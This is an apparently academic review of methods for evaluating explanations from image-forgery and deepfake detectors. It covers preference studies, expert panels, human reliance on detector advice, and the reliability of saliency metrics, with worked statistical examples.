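The basic model has no place for ties, and the way researchers handle them can change a headline result. For *XPlainVerse*, Narang and colleagues recruited ten people from research groups at their own institutions and had them choose between explanations, with ties allowed. In one comparison, the benchmark's technical explanations competed with explanations in the style of SIDA, the earlier detector. The technical explanations won 64.8% of the judgements, tied 13.1% and lost 22.2%. Without the ties, their win rate becomes

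$$\frac{64.8}{64.8+22.2}=74.5\%$$

Dropping ties raises the figure by almost ten points, to 74.5%, even though the judgements are the same. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives about 71%. Dropping ties also hides how often people saw no difference. If half of all judgements had been ties and the rest had split in the same proportion, the result would still be 74.5%.

An extended version of the model keeps the ties by adding a parameter ν for how readily people declare one:

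$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{s_i s_j}}{s_i+s_j+\nu\sqrt{s_i s_j}}$$

In the SIDA comparison, the technical explanations are about 2.9 times as strong, and ν is about 0.35. A reader can work out all three percentages from these two numbers.

### Comparing heatmaps of faces

Researchers might want to ask people which heatmaps they prefer, as well as which text explanations. In face verification, for example, a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Nobody can mark the exact pixels that make a face belong to someone, so a region score has no correct region to compare the heatmap with.

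*Subjective performance assessment protocol for visual explanations-based face verification explainability* (Bousnina, Ascenso and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for comparing heatmaps in pairs and tries it on two tools, FV-RISE and CorrRISE, which both use the random masks of RISE. Subjects chose the better of two heatmaps for the same decision or declared a tie. Some pairs appeared twice, and some appeared again with the two heatmaps swapped. The researchers excluded anyone who gave more than three inconsistent answers, which removed one subject and left 22 for the program's acceptances and 23 for its rejections.

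| Program's decision | FV-RISE preferred | CorrRISE preferred | Ties | CorrRISE's share, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 215 | 254 | 191 | 0.530 |
| Wrong acceptance | 251 | 259 | 150 | 0.506 |
| Correct rejection | 277 | 270 | 143 | 0.495 |
| Wrong rejection | 286 | 281 | 123 | 0.496 |

Bousnina and colleagues concluded that CorrRISE explains correct acceptances better, but its lead there is 39 votes out of the 469 that were not ties. Even if the votes were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100. The other three results are nearly even, as the researchers expected from two such similar tools. With only two tools to compare, they also couldn't look for circular preferences like those of the 90 moderators.

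The repeated and swapped pairs are a sensible check on whether subjects pay attention, but they can't show whether subjects have good reasons for their choices, because someone who always picks the tidier heatmap will pass.

### Panels of experts

*REVEAL* (Cao, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compares the explanations of its detector, which writes out a chain of evidence before its verdict, with those of AIGI-Holmes, another detector that explains its verdicts. Three annotators with research backgrounds in AI judged the explanations for 50 real and 50 generated images. For each image, they chose the text they preferred overall without seeing the systems' names, and the text with at least two votes won. Cao and colleagues report a 26% advantage for REVEAL. If this means percentage points, REVEAL won 63 images and AIGI-Holmes 37.

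Wen and colleagues had five forensic experts compare BusterX++ with GPT-5.2 on 50 generated images and 50 generated videos. They describe the study as double-blind, with anonymous texts in random order. The instructions listed five criteria:

- evidence: visible cues support the claims;
- specificity: the cues are concrete;
- consistency: the points don't contradict one another;
- coverage: the text deals with the major visual and temporal aspects;
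- clarity: a reader can follow the text and check the cues.

Each expert then cast a vote, and BusterX++ won the majority on 82 of the 100 samples.

A majority vote can make a modest lead look large. If each of five experts independently prefers BusterX++ with probability *p* on every sample, the panel prefers it with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

If five annotators vote independently, the majority will prefer an explanation 82% of the time when each annotator has only about a 69% chance of preferring it. With three annotators, a panel result of 63% corresponds to about 59% for each annotator. Publishing the individual votes would show how close the decisions were.

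Some of the votes may also have depended on whether the verdicts were correct. All 100 samples in the BusterX++ study were fakes. On the three parts of an earlier video benchmark, GPT-5.2 recognised between 51% and 62% of the fakes, and BusterX++ between 71% and 97%. An expert who knows that a video is fake will reject a text that calls it real, however well it reads. Comparing only samples on which both systems gave the correct verdict would avoid this problem. The problem probably matters less for REVEAL, which correctly classified 95.3% of the images in its own benchmark, compared with 93.1% for AIGI-Holmes.

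### Different readers, different winners

Forensic experts may want different things from an explanation than moderators do. *LayLens* (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used a multimodal model to rewrite FakeShield's technical explanations in plain language, with a short statement and an emoji for each suspicious region. Fifteen people, three of whom had used a deepfake detector before, each looked at ten manipulated images. They preferred the simple version in 65.3% of the 150 cases and said in 81.3% that it was less taxing to understand. In at least 24 cases, someone found the simple version less taxing but did not prefer it.

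The researchers also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to assess whether the simple version seemed easier, clearer and more accurate. The test ranks the differences between paired ratings by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions were equal, was 0.000003 for ease, 0.01 for clarity and 0.30 for accuracy. The simple version seemed easier and clearer, but the study found no reliable difference in how accurate it seemed.

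Even a version that seems accurate can repeat FakeShield's errors, such as describing an authentic part of a face as manipulated. Twelve of the 15 participants said the experience had made them more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. But every image in the study was manipulated, so none of them saw a clear, simple explanation that wrongly called a genuine photograph fake.

Narang and colleagues returned to the question of style in *XPlainVerse*, where ten evaluators compared simple and technical explanations of 29 images. They answered separately for themselves, for ordinary users and for technical analysts. The table shows the 168 answers to each question as percentages.

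| Judged for | Simple | Technical | Both or either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 33.6 | 49.3 | 14.2 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary users | 46.5 | 38.3 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| Technical analysts | 7.5 | 73.9 | 16.9 | 1.6 |

The preferred style changes with the audience, but the evidence is much stronger for analysts than for ordinary users. The simple style's 8-point lead for ordinary users is within the margin of error, which is about 14 points even if all the answers are independent. The evaluators were also guessing what ordinary users would want. They themselves preferred the technical style, whereas most choices in the LayLens study went to the simple one. A single Bradley-Terry strength for each style would average over these differences, so a company that serves both moderators and forensic analysts would need separate strengths for each group.

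### Machines against human writers

The most surprising result in *XPlainVerse* comes from comparing the machine-written technical explanations with ones that people had written for the same 30 images. The figures are again percentages of 168 judgements.

| Criterion | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding in the image | 60.3 | 7.1 | 32.5 |
| Specificity | 67.3 | 7.8 | 24.9 |
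| Completeness | 64.3 | 9.2 | 26.5 |
| Fewer unsupported claims | 47.3 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| Overall preference | 61.8 | 8.2 | 30.0 |

The models had the editing instruction and a list of differences extracted in another step, which the human writers didn't have. So the result doesn't show that models are better at finding flaws, and it gives even less reason to think that a detector with only the customer's upload would write better explanations than a person.

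The lead of 32 points is also less certain than it would be with 168 independent judgements, because the judgements concern only 30 images. If everyone who saw an image agreed about it, the judgements would contain no more information than 30 independent ones. The margin of error is between 14 and 32 points, depending on how much the evaluators agreed.

The machines' explanations probably benefited from being thorough. One, four sentences long, is about a construction crane that an editing model had added to a street scene. It lists four flaws: the base doesn't meet the ground, the crane casts no contact shadow, some beams look blurred or disconnected, and the light on the crane is too even. A reader who confirms the first flaw may trust the other three without checking them.

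### When the judge can't check the evidence

Readers are the authority on some qualities of an explanation. If the moderator finds a sentence confusing, it is confusing to her, whatever a measurement shows. But her preference is weaker evidence about whether the sentence is true.

The evaluators in *XPlainVerse* seem to have noticed this limit themselves. They declared a tie in 25.5% of judgements about unsupported claims, but in fewer than 10% of judgements on every other criterion. Sometimes both texts may have been equally sound, but often the evaluators may have been unable to tell. In another part of the study, they called the benchmark's fake images real in 44.9% of judgements and manipulated in 46.1%.

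Suppose a moderator has to choose between a clumsy true explanation and a fluent false one. In 40% of cases she manages to check the evidence and picks the true one. In the other 60% she picks the one that reads better, so the false explanation wins 60% of the votes. Asking more moderators only makes this estimate more precise. Deciding by majority vote would do worse, since a panel of five moderators who each independently pick the true explanation 40% of the time would choose the false one in 68% of cases.

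Some claims are almost impossible for a reader to check. REVEAL's explanations refer to filtered versions of an image and to its frequency spectrum, a plot of how much coarse and fine detail it contains. An annotator who has only the photograph and two texts can't tell whether the spectrum has an unusual concentration of energy. Cao and colleagues took their result as evidence that REVEAL's explanations are "more coherent, persuasive" and closer to what people expect of an explanation. Such a study can measure those qualities, but a false claim about the spectrum could have them too.

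Wen and colleagues addressed the problem with a separate audit. Five experts examined 100 fakes that BusterX++ had identified correctly, and a majority judged the flaws it cited to be visible in 87 of them. This is more direct evidence that the cited flaws are real than the 82% preference. But the same experts had selected the fakes for the paper's benchmark, keeping only those that at least three of them had mistaken for real. If the audited samples came from that benchmark, most of the panel had missed the flaws until they read the model's explanation. The explanation may have drawn their attention to real flaws or led them to see flaws that weren't there. To find out, researchers could add untouched photographs paired with explanations that cite invented flaws, and count how often the experts confirm those flaws.

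Blinding doesn't help a judge verify what an explanation says about a shadow or a texture. It does reduce other problems. Experts who don't know which system wrote a text can't deliberately favour their colleagues' work, and a random order keeps either system from always coming first. However, a distinctive style can still reveal which system wrote a text.

Separate criteria help more, as long as researchers collect and report a result for each. Without separate results, the overall lead in *XPlainVerse* would have hidden the weaker result on unsupported claims. Wen and colleagues gave their experts five criteria but reported only one winner for each sample, so readers can't tell whether BusterX++ won because its evidence was better or its prose was clearer. Even separate answers can influence one another, since someone who likes a text may judge everything about it favourably. That might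 be why two questions about evidence in the EviDet comparison produced such similar results.

A judge who has the original photograph can check whether an explanation points to the right place. If the original mug has no crack, she knows that an explanation blaming the crack has found the right place. She still has to examine the fake to see whether the painted crack casts a shadow. Like annotators who are told where the edit is, she may also become too ready to see flaws there.

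Researchers could measure both effects by asking the judge to choose twice, before and after she sees the original. If she prefers a fluent explanation 70% of the time before but only 45% after, much of its appeal came from claims she couldn't check without the original. A fully generated picture has no original, so the better safeguard is to audit the individual claims, with invented flaws mixed in as a control.

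## The view that a good explanation improves decisions

The marketplace pays for a detector so that its moderator gets more refund decisions right. On this view, an explanation is good if she decides better with it than with the verdict alone. Overlap with an edit mask, a drop after deletion and a high win rate matter only if they lead to better decisions. A researcher who made the edits knows which decisions are correct and can count them, so this test, unlike a preference study, works even if the moderator can't check the sentence about the shadow.

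Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put this argument in terms of decision theory. The researcher first specifies the possible actions *a* (refund or refuse), the possible states of the world *s* (genuine or edited) and a utility *u*(*a*, *s*) for each combination. She then assigns people at random to see the explanation or not. The behavioural value of the explanation is the difference in average utility between the two groups:

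$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{\text{with}}[u(a,s)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{without}}[u(a,s)]$$

If every correct decision is worth 1 and every error 0, this is the difference in accuracy. A marketplace can give the two errors different values if it considers refusing an honest customer worse than paying a dishonest one.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on how explanations can improve decisions. Because software computes the heatmap from the photograph and the detector's output, an ideal reasoner who has both, and knows how they relate to editing, learns nothing new from the heatmap. Explanations help people only because people overlook or misuse some of the information they already have. The ideal reasoner's score is therefore the upper limit for everyone with the same information. If compression has destroyed every trace of an edit, no heatmap can help the moderator find it.

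### Following right and wrong advice

Team accuracy is the share of correct final decisions made by people who see the AI's advice. People can lose accuracy through over-reliance (following wrong advice) or under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

Suppose moderators judge 100 photographs with the help of a detector that classifies 80 of them correctly. When the moderators see only the detector's verdicts, they follow 64 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. When they also see explanations, they follow 76 of the right verdicts and 16 of the wrong ones.

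| | Verdict alone | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 80 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 80% |

The explanations raise team accuracy by six points, so they have improved decisions. But the moderators now accept most of the detector's mistakes, and their 80 correct decisions are no more than the detector would make alone.

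If the detector is right with probability *p*, and people follow right advice at a rate *a* and reject wrong advice at a rate *r*, then

$$\text{Team accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,r$$

Suppose an explanation makes people follow right and wrong advice more often by the same amount δ. If the detector is right with probability *p*, their accuracy changes by *p*δ − (1 − *p*)δ = (2*p* − 1)δ. This is a gain whenever the detector is right more than half the time, so an explanation can raise accuracy just by being persuasive.

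To find out whether people have become better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, a researcher can compare how often they follow each. In the example, the gap shrinks from 30 points (80% against 50%) to 15 points (95% against 80%). Some of this is a ceiling effect, since rates close to 100% have little room to differ. Signal detection theory corrects for that by converting each rate to a position *z* on the normal curve:

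$$d'=z(\text{right advice followed})-z(\text{wrong advice followed})$$

The result is 0.84 without explanations and 0.80 with them. The moderators distinguish good verdicts from bad ones about as well as before, and have mainly become more willing to say yes.

Whether this is good for the marketplace depends on how harmful each type of error is. With explanations, the moderators reject 4 right verdicts instead of 16, but follow 16 wrong ones instead of 10. If following a wrong verdict is *c* times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the total harm changes from 16 + 10*c* to 4 + 16*c*, so the explanations increase it when *c* exceeds 2.

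### Asking for an answer before the advice

A moderator who agrees with an AI's wrong verdict might have been misled by it, or might have made the same mistake on her own. To find out which happened, researchers ask for her answer before they show the advice, then let her change it. Twenty of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used such a procedure.

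Researchers can define over-reliance more strictly if they record each person's answer before showing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which someone starts with the right answer and gives it up for wrong advice. When the first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. For the remaining cases, relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep despite wrong advice.

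Suppose the moderators' first answers already match the detector on 8 of the 20 wrong verdicts, and they leave those answers unchanged. With the verdict alone, they follow 10 wrong verdicts in all, so they give up a correct answer in 2 of the other 12 cases. Their relative self-reliance is 10/12, or 83%. With explanations, they give up 8 of those 12 correct answers, and their relative self-reliance falls to 33%. The simple over-reliance rates of 50% and 80% understate the effect of the explanations because both include the eight mistakes that the moderators would have made anyway.

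A drawback of this procedure is that having to commit to an answer may make people look more carefully than a busy moderator who sees the photograph and the score together. But asking people how much they trust the detector is no substitute for the procedure. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, without assessing its advice.

### Experiments with fake faces

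An early large experiment found no benefit from heatmaps. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, recruited 1,560 people online. In the main part, 1,260 of them classified 18 faces as real or synthetic without help, then 18 new ones with help from a detector. Some saw the detector's verdict, some saw a class activation map (a heatmap similar to Grad-CAM's), and some saw both. Two-thirds of the faces came from six image generators of a type standard at the time.

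People were right about 56% of the time without help, with the map alone, and with both the map and the verdict. With the verdict alone they reached 59%, or 61% when it came from the better of two types of detector. Adding the map to the verdict made people agree with the detector more often, but this didn't help them because the two types of detector were right only about 50% and 60% of the time. All these figures are below the 67% that someone would have scored by calling every face synthetic.

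Boyd and colleagues then replaced the detector with prepared verdicts that were right 90% of the time. People's accuracy rose only to 63%, and to 65% when they were told how reliable the verdicts were. The main problem here was under-reliance, so an explanation that made people follow the verdicts more often would have helped a great deal.

*The Impact of Neural Network Visualizations on User Decision Making* (Brna, 2025), a master's thesis from Brno University of Technology, looked more closely at what happens when the detector is wrong. Brna randomly divided 204 people into three groups, who judged the same 60 faces, half of them deepfakes. A control group had no help, a second group saw the detector's score as a percentage, and a third saw the score and a Grad-CAM++ heatmap. Brna chose the images so that the detector was wrong about half of them.

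| Accuracy | No help | Score | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images (average) | 66.6% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Detector right (median, approximate) | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Detector wrong (median, approximate) | 60% | 52% | 57% |

The overall differences were not significant. The score helped people when it was right and misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

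Brna concludes that the findings "strongly confirm" that heatmaps reduce the harm from blind trust, but the evidence is weaker. When the detector was wrong, the group that saw only the score did significantly worse than the control group, and the group that saw heatmaps did not. This doesn't establish that the heatmaps made the difference, because the direct comparison, 57% with the heatmap and 52% without it, was not statistically significant (p = 0.170).

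The heatmaps did have a significant advantage on a measure that includes confidence. A confident correct answer earns up to one point, and a confident error loses up to one. On images that the detector got wrong, the typical score was 0.048 with heatmaps and −0.031 without them (p = 0.048). People with heatmaps may have been less confident when the detector misled them, which would be useful if a doubtful moderator can pass a case to a colleague. However, they most often rated the heatmaps only "slightly" helpful.

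*Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), a workshop paper from the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, reports an experiment on deepfake faces with a representative sample of 381 UK residents. Visual explanations significantly increased accuracy and trust, but they did not improve appropriate reliance. Participants who saw explanations frequently followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice. The explanations were a success by team accuracy alone, but the increase in trust would concern a marketplace because participants did not get better at judging when to distrust the detector.

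### Showing the verdict as a distortion

Part of the problem may be that a heatmap's red patch doesn't make a flaw any easier to see. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, tested a different visual indicator for deepfake videos. Their software predicts where a viewer could notice an artefact and exaggerates the motion there, so that the face ripples and warps. The result, which they call a caricature, conveys the detector's verdict and draws attention to the flaws behind it.

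In the experiment, 298 people rated videos on a scale from certainly real to certainly fake. They then saw the model's verdict, either as a line of text or as a caricature, and could change their rating. On fake videos, people changed their ratings more often after seeing a caricature than after reading text. Their final accuracy was also higher with caricatures when the fakes were of medium or high difficulty, but did not differ on easy ones.

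However, the experiment couldn't reveal over-reliance because the indicator was never wrong. To test it under ideal conditions, Josephs and colleagues used the true labels instead of a detector's output. A real detector would sometimes mistake a genuine face for a fake, and the software would then distort it. An indicator that persuades people more often when it is right may well also persuade them more often when it is wrong.

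### Explanations of used-car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photographs and the technical specifications. The researchers selected the listings so that this advice was right 75% of the time, judged against the opinion of three automotive experts. Half the participants also received a written explanation.

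With explanations, the odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%. The gain came from people following the AI more often when it was right, which they did in 74.6% of cases with explanations and 69.9% without, a significant increase. There was no sign that they became better at catching its errors, as they overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant.

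Mishra and colleagues also varied whether people saw separate verdicts for the photographs and the specifications. Average accuracy was 61.8% in the group with only the overall verdict and 66.9% in the group with separate verdicts and explanations. Both groups would have reached 75% by following every piece of advice.

The separate verdicts were more clearly harmful than the explanations. They reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The whole effect came from listings on which the two verdicts agreed, where overrides fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. People treated the agreement as confirmation, although the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed. The moderator could make the same mistake when a heatmap and a sentence both point to the crack. If the language model wrote its sentence after receiving the detector's verdict, the sentence is not independent evidence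 for that verdict.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed to expose errors because they described how the AI had reached its advice and added no evidence about the car. A forensic explanation can do better if it names something the moderator can check, such as a missing shadow. Guo and colleagues argue that even an explanation that shows no flaw can improve a decision if it leads people to make better use of what they know. The heatmap that highlighted the corner of the table did this by giving the moderator grounds to doubt the score.

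### Large samples and rare errors

Over-reliance can only occur when the advice is wrong, so the better the detector, the harder it is to study. In the used-car experiment, each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change Δ in the override rate at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bar r\,(1-\bar r)}{\Delta^2}$$

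decisions about wrong advice in each group, where *r̄* is the average of the two rates. For an increase from 40% to 45%, this comes to about 1,530 decisions, or 380 people per group with four decisions each. If the AI were right 95% of the time, 16 cases would include fewer than one error on average, and each group would need more than 1,900 people. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants in total.

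Researchers can save effort by including more of the detector's errors, as Brna did, but then they are testing a detector that no marketplace would use. Brna's two networks were right on about 92% of ordinary test images. If people responded to a detector that accurate as they did in the experiment, they would be right about 71% of the time without help and 76% with the score, with or without the heatmap, based on the medians in the table. AI help made no clear difference in the experiment, but here it would raise accuracy by about five percentage points. The heatmap's possible advantage when the detector is wrong would add less than half a point, although those are the cases in which an honest customer might lose a refund.

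This projection is rough because people adapt to the detector. Nobody told the people in Boyd and colleagues' experiment how reliable the verdicts were, yet they agreed with 63% of verdicts when 90% were right and with 48% when only 10% were right. Moderators who rarely see the detector fail may therefore check it less than Brna's participants did.

The proportion of fakes in an experiment also affects how well people detect them. In a study by Josephs and colleagues, participants without AI help caught 73% of deepfakes when half the videos were fake, but only 55% when a fifth were. If most refund photographs are genuine, an experiment with equal numbers of real and edited ones will probably overstate the share of edited photographs that moderators catch at work.

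Results also depend on who takes part. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used laypeople, often on tasks outside their experience. In the used-car study, people who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. An explanation that helps a newcomer may not help a moderator who has seen thousands of cracked mugs. But people who resist advice are not necessarily more skilled. Josephs and colleagues found that people changed their ratings less often if they were more confident at the start, but not if they were more accurate at the start.

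### Why an explanation failed

A developer may not learn what to fix even from a well-run study. Suppose one group of moderators follows 64 of 80 right verdicts and 10 of 20 wrong ones, while another follows 72 of the right verdicts and 18 of the wrong ones. Both groups make 74 correct decisions. The first can partly tell right verdicts from wrong ones but rejects too many right ones. The second follows 90% of both right and wrong verdicts, so it can't tell them apart. The first group might benefit from learning how reliable the detector is, while the second needs better evidence about individual photographs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these two kinds of loss by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task.

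Guo and colleagues' upper limit also helps show whether an explanation had anything to contribute. They reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and their unaided decisions were little better than a guess based on how common deception was. Heatmaps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and none of the explanations produced a reliable gain. Guo and colleagues point out that a pilot study without explanations could have predicted this.

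The hotel review study also shows that a gain can be hard to interpret. Accuracy rose by 7 points in a group that saw random heatmaps, which highlighted words without regard to the model. The 95% range was 3 to 10 points for the random heatmaps and 7 to 13 for the real ones, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. Any highlighting might make people read more carefully or take the AI more seriously. A decision study therefore needs a trivial control as much as a region score does. Neither Boyd and colleagues nor Brna included one, so even a clear improvement with their heatmaps would not have shown that people learned anything from the position of the red patches.

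## The view that no single score measures explanation quality

The moderate form of this view is that explanation quality consists of separate properties, which researchers should report separately. The tests so far measure a heatmap method's overlap with the edit masks, the drop after deletion, its win rate and the change in team accuracy. If a researcher averages these results into one grade, a method that marks every edit but ignores the detector could get the same grade as one that is fairly good at everything. A stronger form of the view holds that the metrics themselves, or even explanations produced after the fact, are unsound.

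*Hidden Monotonicity* contains an extreme example of a heatmap that does well on some scores and badly on another. The heatmap is a control that copies the marked region. It gets a perfect 1.000 for both relevance mass and the pointing game, compared with 0.651 and 0.912 for one version of the paper's own method. But in a test that alters the most relevant pixels first, where higher is better, the copy scores only 1.054, while a random order scores 1.585 and the paper's method 1.794. The copy gives every pixel in the region the same relevance, so it can't put the ones that matter most to the network first.

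### Twelve properties

The best-known list of such properties is Co-12, which Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023) compiled in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. All twelve names begin with "Co". Applied to the refund claim for the mug, they lead to these questions:

| Concerns | Property | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Does the explanation describe what the detector did? |
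| Content | Completeness | How much of the detector's behaviour does it cover? |
| Content | Consistency | Does the same photograph always get the same explanation? |
| Content | Continuity | Do nearly identical photographs get similar explanations? |
| Content | Contrastivity | Does the explanation for "fake" differ from the one for "real"? |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Does it use simple features, such as a crack, or obscure ones? |
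| Presentation | Compactness | Is it short? |
| Presentation | Composition | Is its format clear? |
| Presentation | Confidence | Does it indicate how certain it is? |
| User | Context | Does it suit the moderator's task? |
| User | Coherence | Does it fit what people already know or expect? |
| User | Controllability | Can the moderator question or adjust it? |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness. Overlap with an edit mask measures coherence, because it compares the heatmap with what a person would expect to see. A researcher who reports high overlap as correctness is therefore making an untested claim about the detector.

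Some of the properties conflict. For example, a complete account of a neural network would be far too long to be compact. The list also doesn't specify how much each property should count, which depends on the reader. A developer looking for the PNG shortcut needs correctness above all, while a moderator with a queue of claims may care more about compactness.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) uses a shorter list of faithfulness, stability and usefulness to people. Stability corresponds to continuity in Co-12, and the review reports that small changes to eye images made SHAP's explanations much less stable. This would matter to a marketplace that compresses uploads, because if compression moved the red patch from the crack to the tabletop, the moderator wouldn't know which heatmap to believe.

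Scoring each property separately can also change which method ranks first. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (2026) compared five heatmap methods. Grad-CAM++ had the highest overlap and SHAP came third, but SHAP came first on deletion, with an AOPC of 0.61 to Grad-CAM++'s 0.57. That lead of 0.04 is smaller than the reported spread of 0.08 to 0.09, so it may not hold up on other slides.

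### Reliability and validity

Separate scores are only useful if each one measures something. Psychologists, who have the same problem with intelligence and personality tests, distinguish reliability from validity. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A kitchen scale that always shows 100 grams too much is reliable but not valid.

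The pathology study recalculated the overlap with two fixed thresholds and one automatic one, and the methods ranked in the same order each time. It concluded that the differences reflected "genuine attribution quality", but the check shows only that the overlap ranking is reliable across thresholds. A score that rewarded any large highlighted area in the right place could be just as stable.

Validity is much harder to test, because it requires knowing the correct heatmap. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), Marco Huber and his co-authors point out that researchers have often based their metrics on intuition, as they did the explanation methods that the metrics are meant to judge. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tried generating pictures from rules so that they could work out the correct heatmap. This was possible only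 for very simple models, and the results didn't carry over to more complex ones. They tested reliability instead, reasoning that a metric can't be valid unless it is reliable.

### Testing the metrics of 2019

Tomsett and colleagues used one convolutional network, which classified 86% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. They used four heatmap methods to explain its output for 10,000 test pictures, and added an edge filter as a control because its output does not depend on the network.

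They then scored all the maps with two kinds of metric. One was AOPC, the average drop as pixels are replaced. They calculated it both with the most relevant pixels first, where a large drop is good, and with the least relevant first, where a small drop is good. The other metric, called faithfulness in the narrow sense, changes one pixel at a time and computes the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the resulting drop:

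$$F=\rho(R,\Delta),\qquad \Delta_i=f(x)-f(x_i)$$

Here *R* holds the relevance values and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the picture with pixel *i* changed.

To test reliability, they treated each picture as an examiner who grades the heatmap methods. This gave three checks:

| Check | Question | Statistic | Range found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Does the ranking of methods stay the same from picture to picture? | Krippendorff's α | 0.04 to 0.48 |
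| Inter-method | Do scores rise and fall on the same pictures for every method? | Average Spearman correlation | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Internal consistency | Do different metrics agree about one method's maps? | Spearman correlation | −0.22 to 0.77 |

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement *D<sub>o</sub>* with the disagreement *D<sub>e</sub>* expected by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

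If there are only two methods and method A beats method B on a share *p* of a large number of pictures, *D<sub>o</sub>* is 2*p*(1 − *p*) and *D<sub>e</sub>* is 1/2, so alpha is (2*p* − 1)². Researchers often call values below 0.65 unreliable. To reach 0.65, the same method would have to win on about 90% of pictures. An alpha of 0.48, the highest that Tomsett and colleagues found, would correspond to about 85%.

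Even that value is inflated because it includes the edge filter, which usually ranked near the bottom. Without the filter, the metric's highest alpha was 0.37. It fell to 0.13 when the researchers replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour.

The edge filter also revealed a problem with the score's validity. It was among the best performers when the least relevant pixels were replaced first, even though it contains no information about the network. An edge filter gives low relevance to large areas of even colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the network needs. A developer who relied on this score alone could choose an edge filter over a method that explains the network.

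The correlations between metrics are harder to interpret. A good map should score high when the most relevant pixels are changed first and low when the least relevant are changed first, so the two versions of AOPC should correlate negatively if they agree. For SHAP, the correlation was 0.77, probably because some pictures lose their label easily whichever pixels are changed first, and this affects the scores more than the differences between the maps do. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledged that their results for one network show that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

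### Noisy pictures and steady averages

A metric can be too noisy to rank two heatmaps of one photograph and still rank the two methods correctly over thousands. Suppose deleting the pixels that method A marks lowers the score by 0.05 more, on average, than deleting the ones that method B marks. If this difference varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.30, A wins on only about 57% of pictures, and alpha is about 0.02. But the average over *n* independent pictures has a standard error of

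$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 5,000 pictures, the standard error is 0.004, and A's lead is about twelve times that. Tomsett and colleagues' averages were also very precise, despite the variation from picture to picture.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) provides such averages for photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The researchers replaced 16-by-16-pixel patches in order of relevance and calculated the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. VGG16-TV and VGG16-ND are two versions of the same network. Shapley value sampling adds the parts of a picture in random orders to estimate how much each part contributes.

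| Network | Random order | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-TV | 8.32 | 7.08 | 6.18 | 5.78 | 4.91 |
| VGG16-ND | 7.85 | 6.24 | 6.23 | 4.91 | 4.64 |
| NFNet-F0 | 5.42 | 5.16 | 4.88 | 3.64 | 3.77 |

Most figures are averages over 5,000 photographs, with error bars of at most 0.06. Shapley value sampling is so slow that the researchers ran it on only a tenth of the photographs, and its error bars reach 0.13.

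All four methods beat the random order on all three networks, which makes twelve comparisons. If no method were better than random and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false success at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by twelve, which gives a limit of about 0.4% for each comparison. The narrowest lead, 0.26 for gradient × input on NFNet-F0, still passes. Even if each error bar is only one standard error, a lead that large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time.

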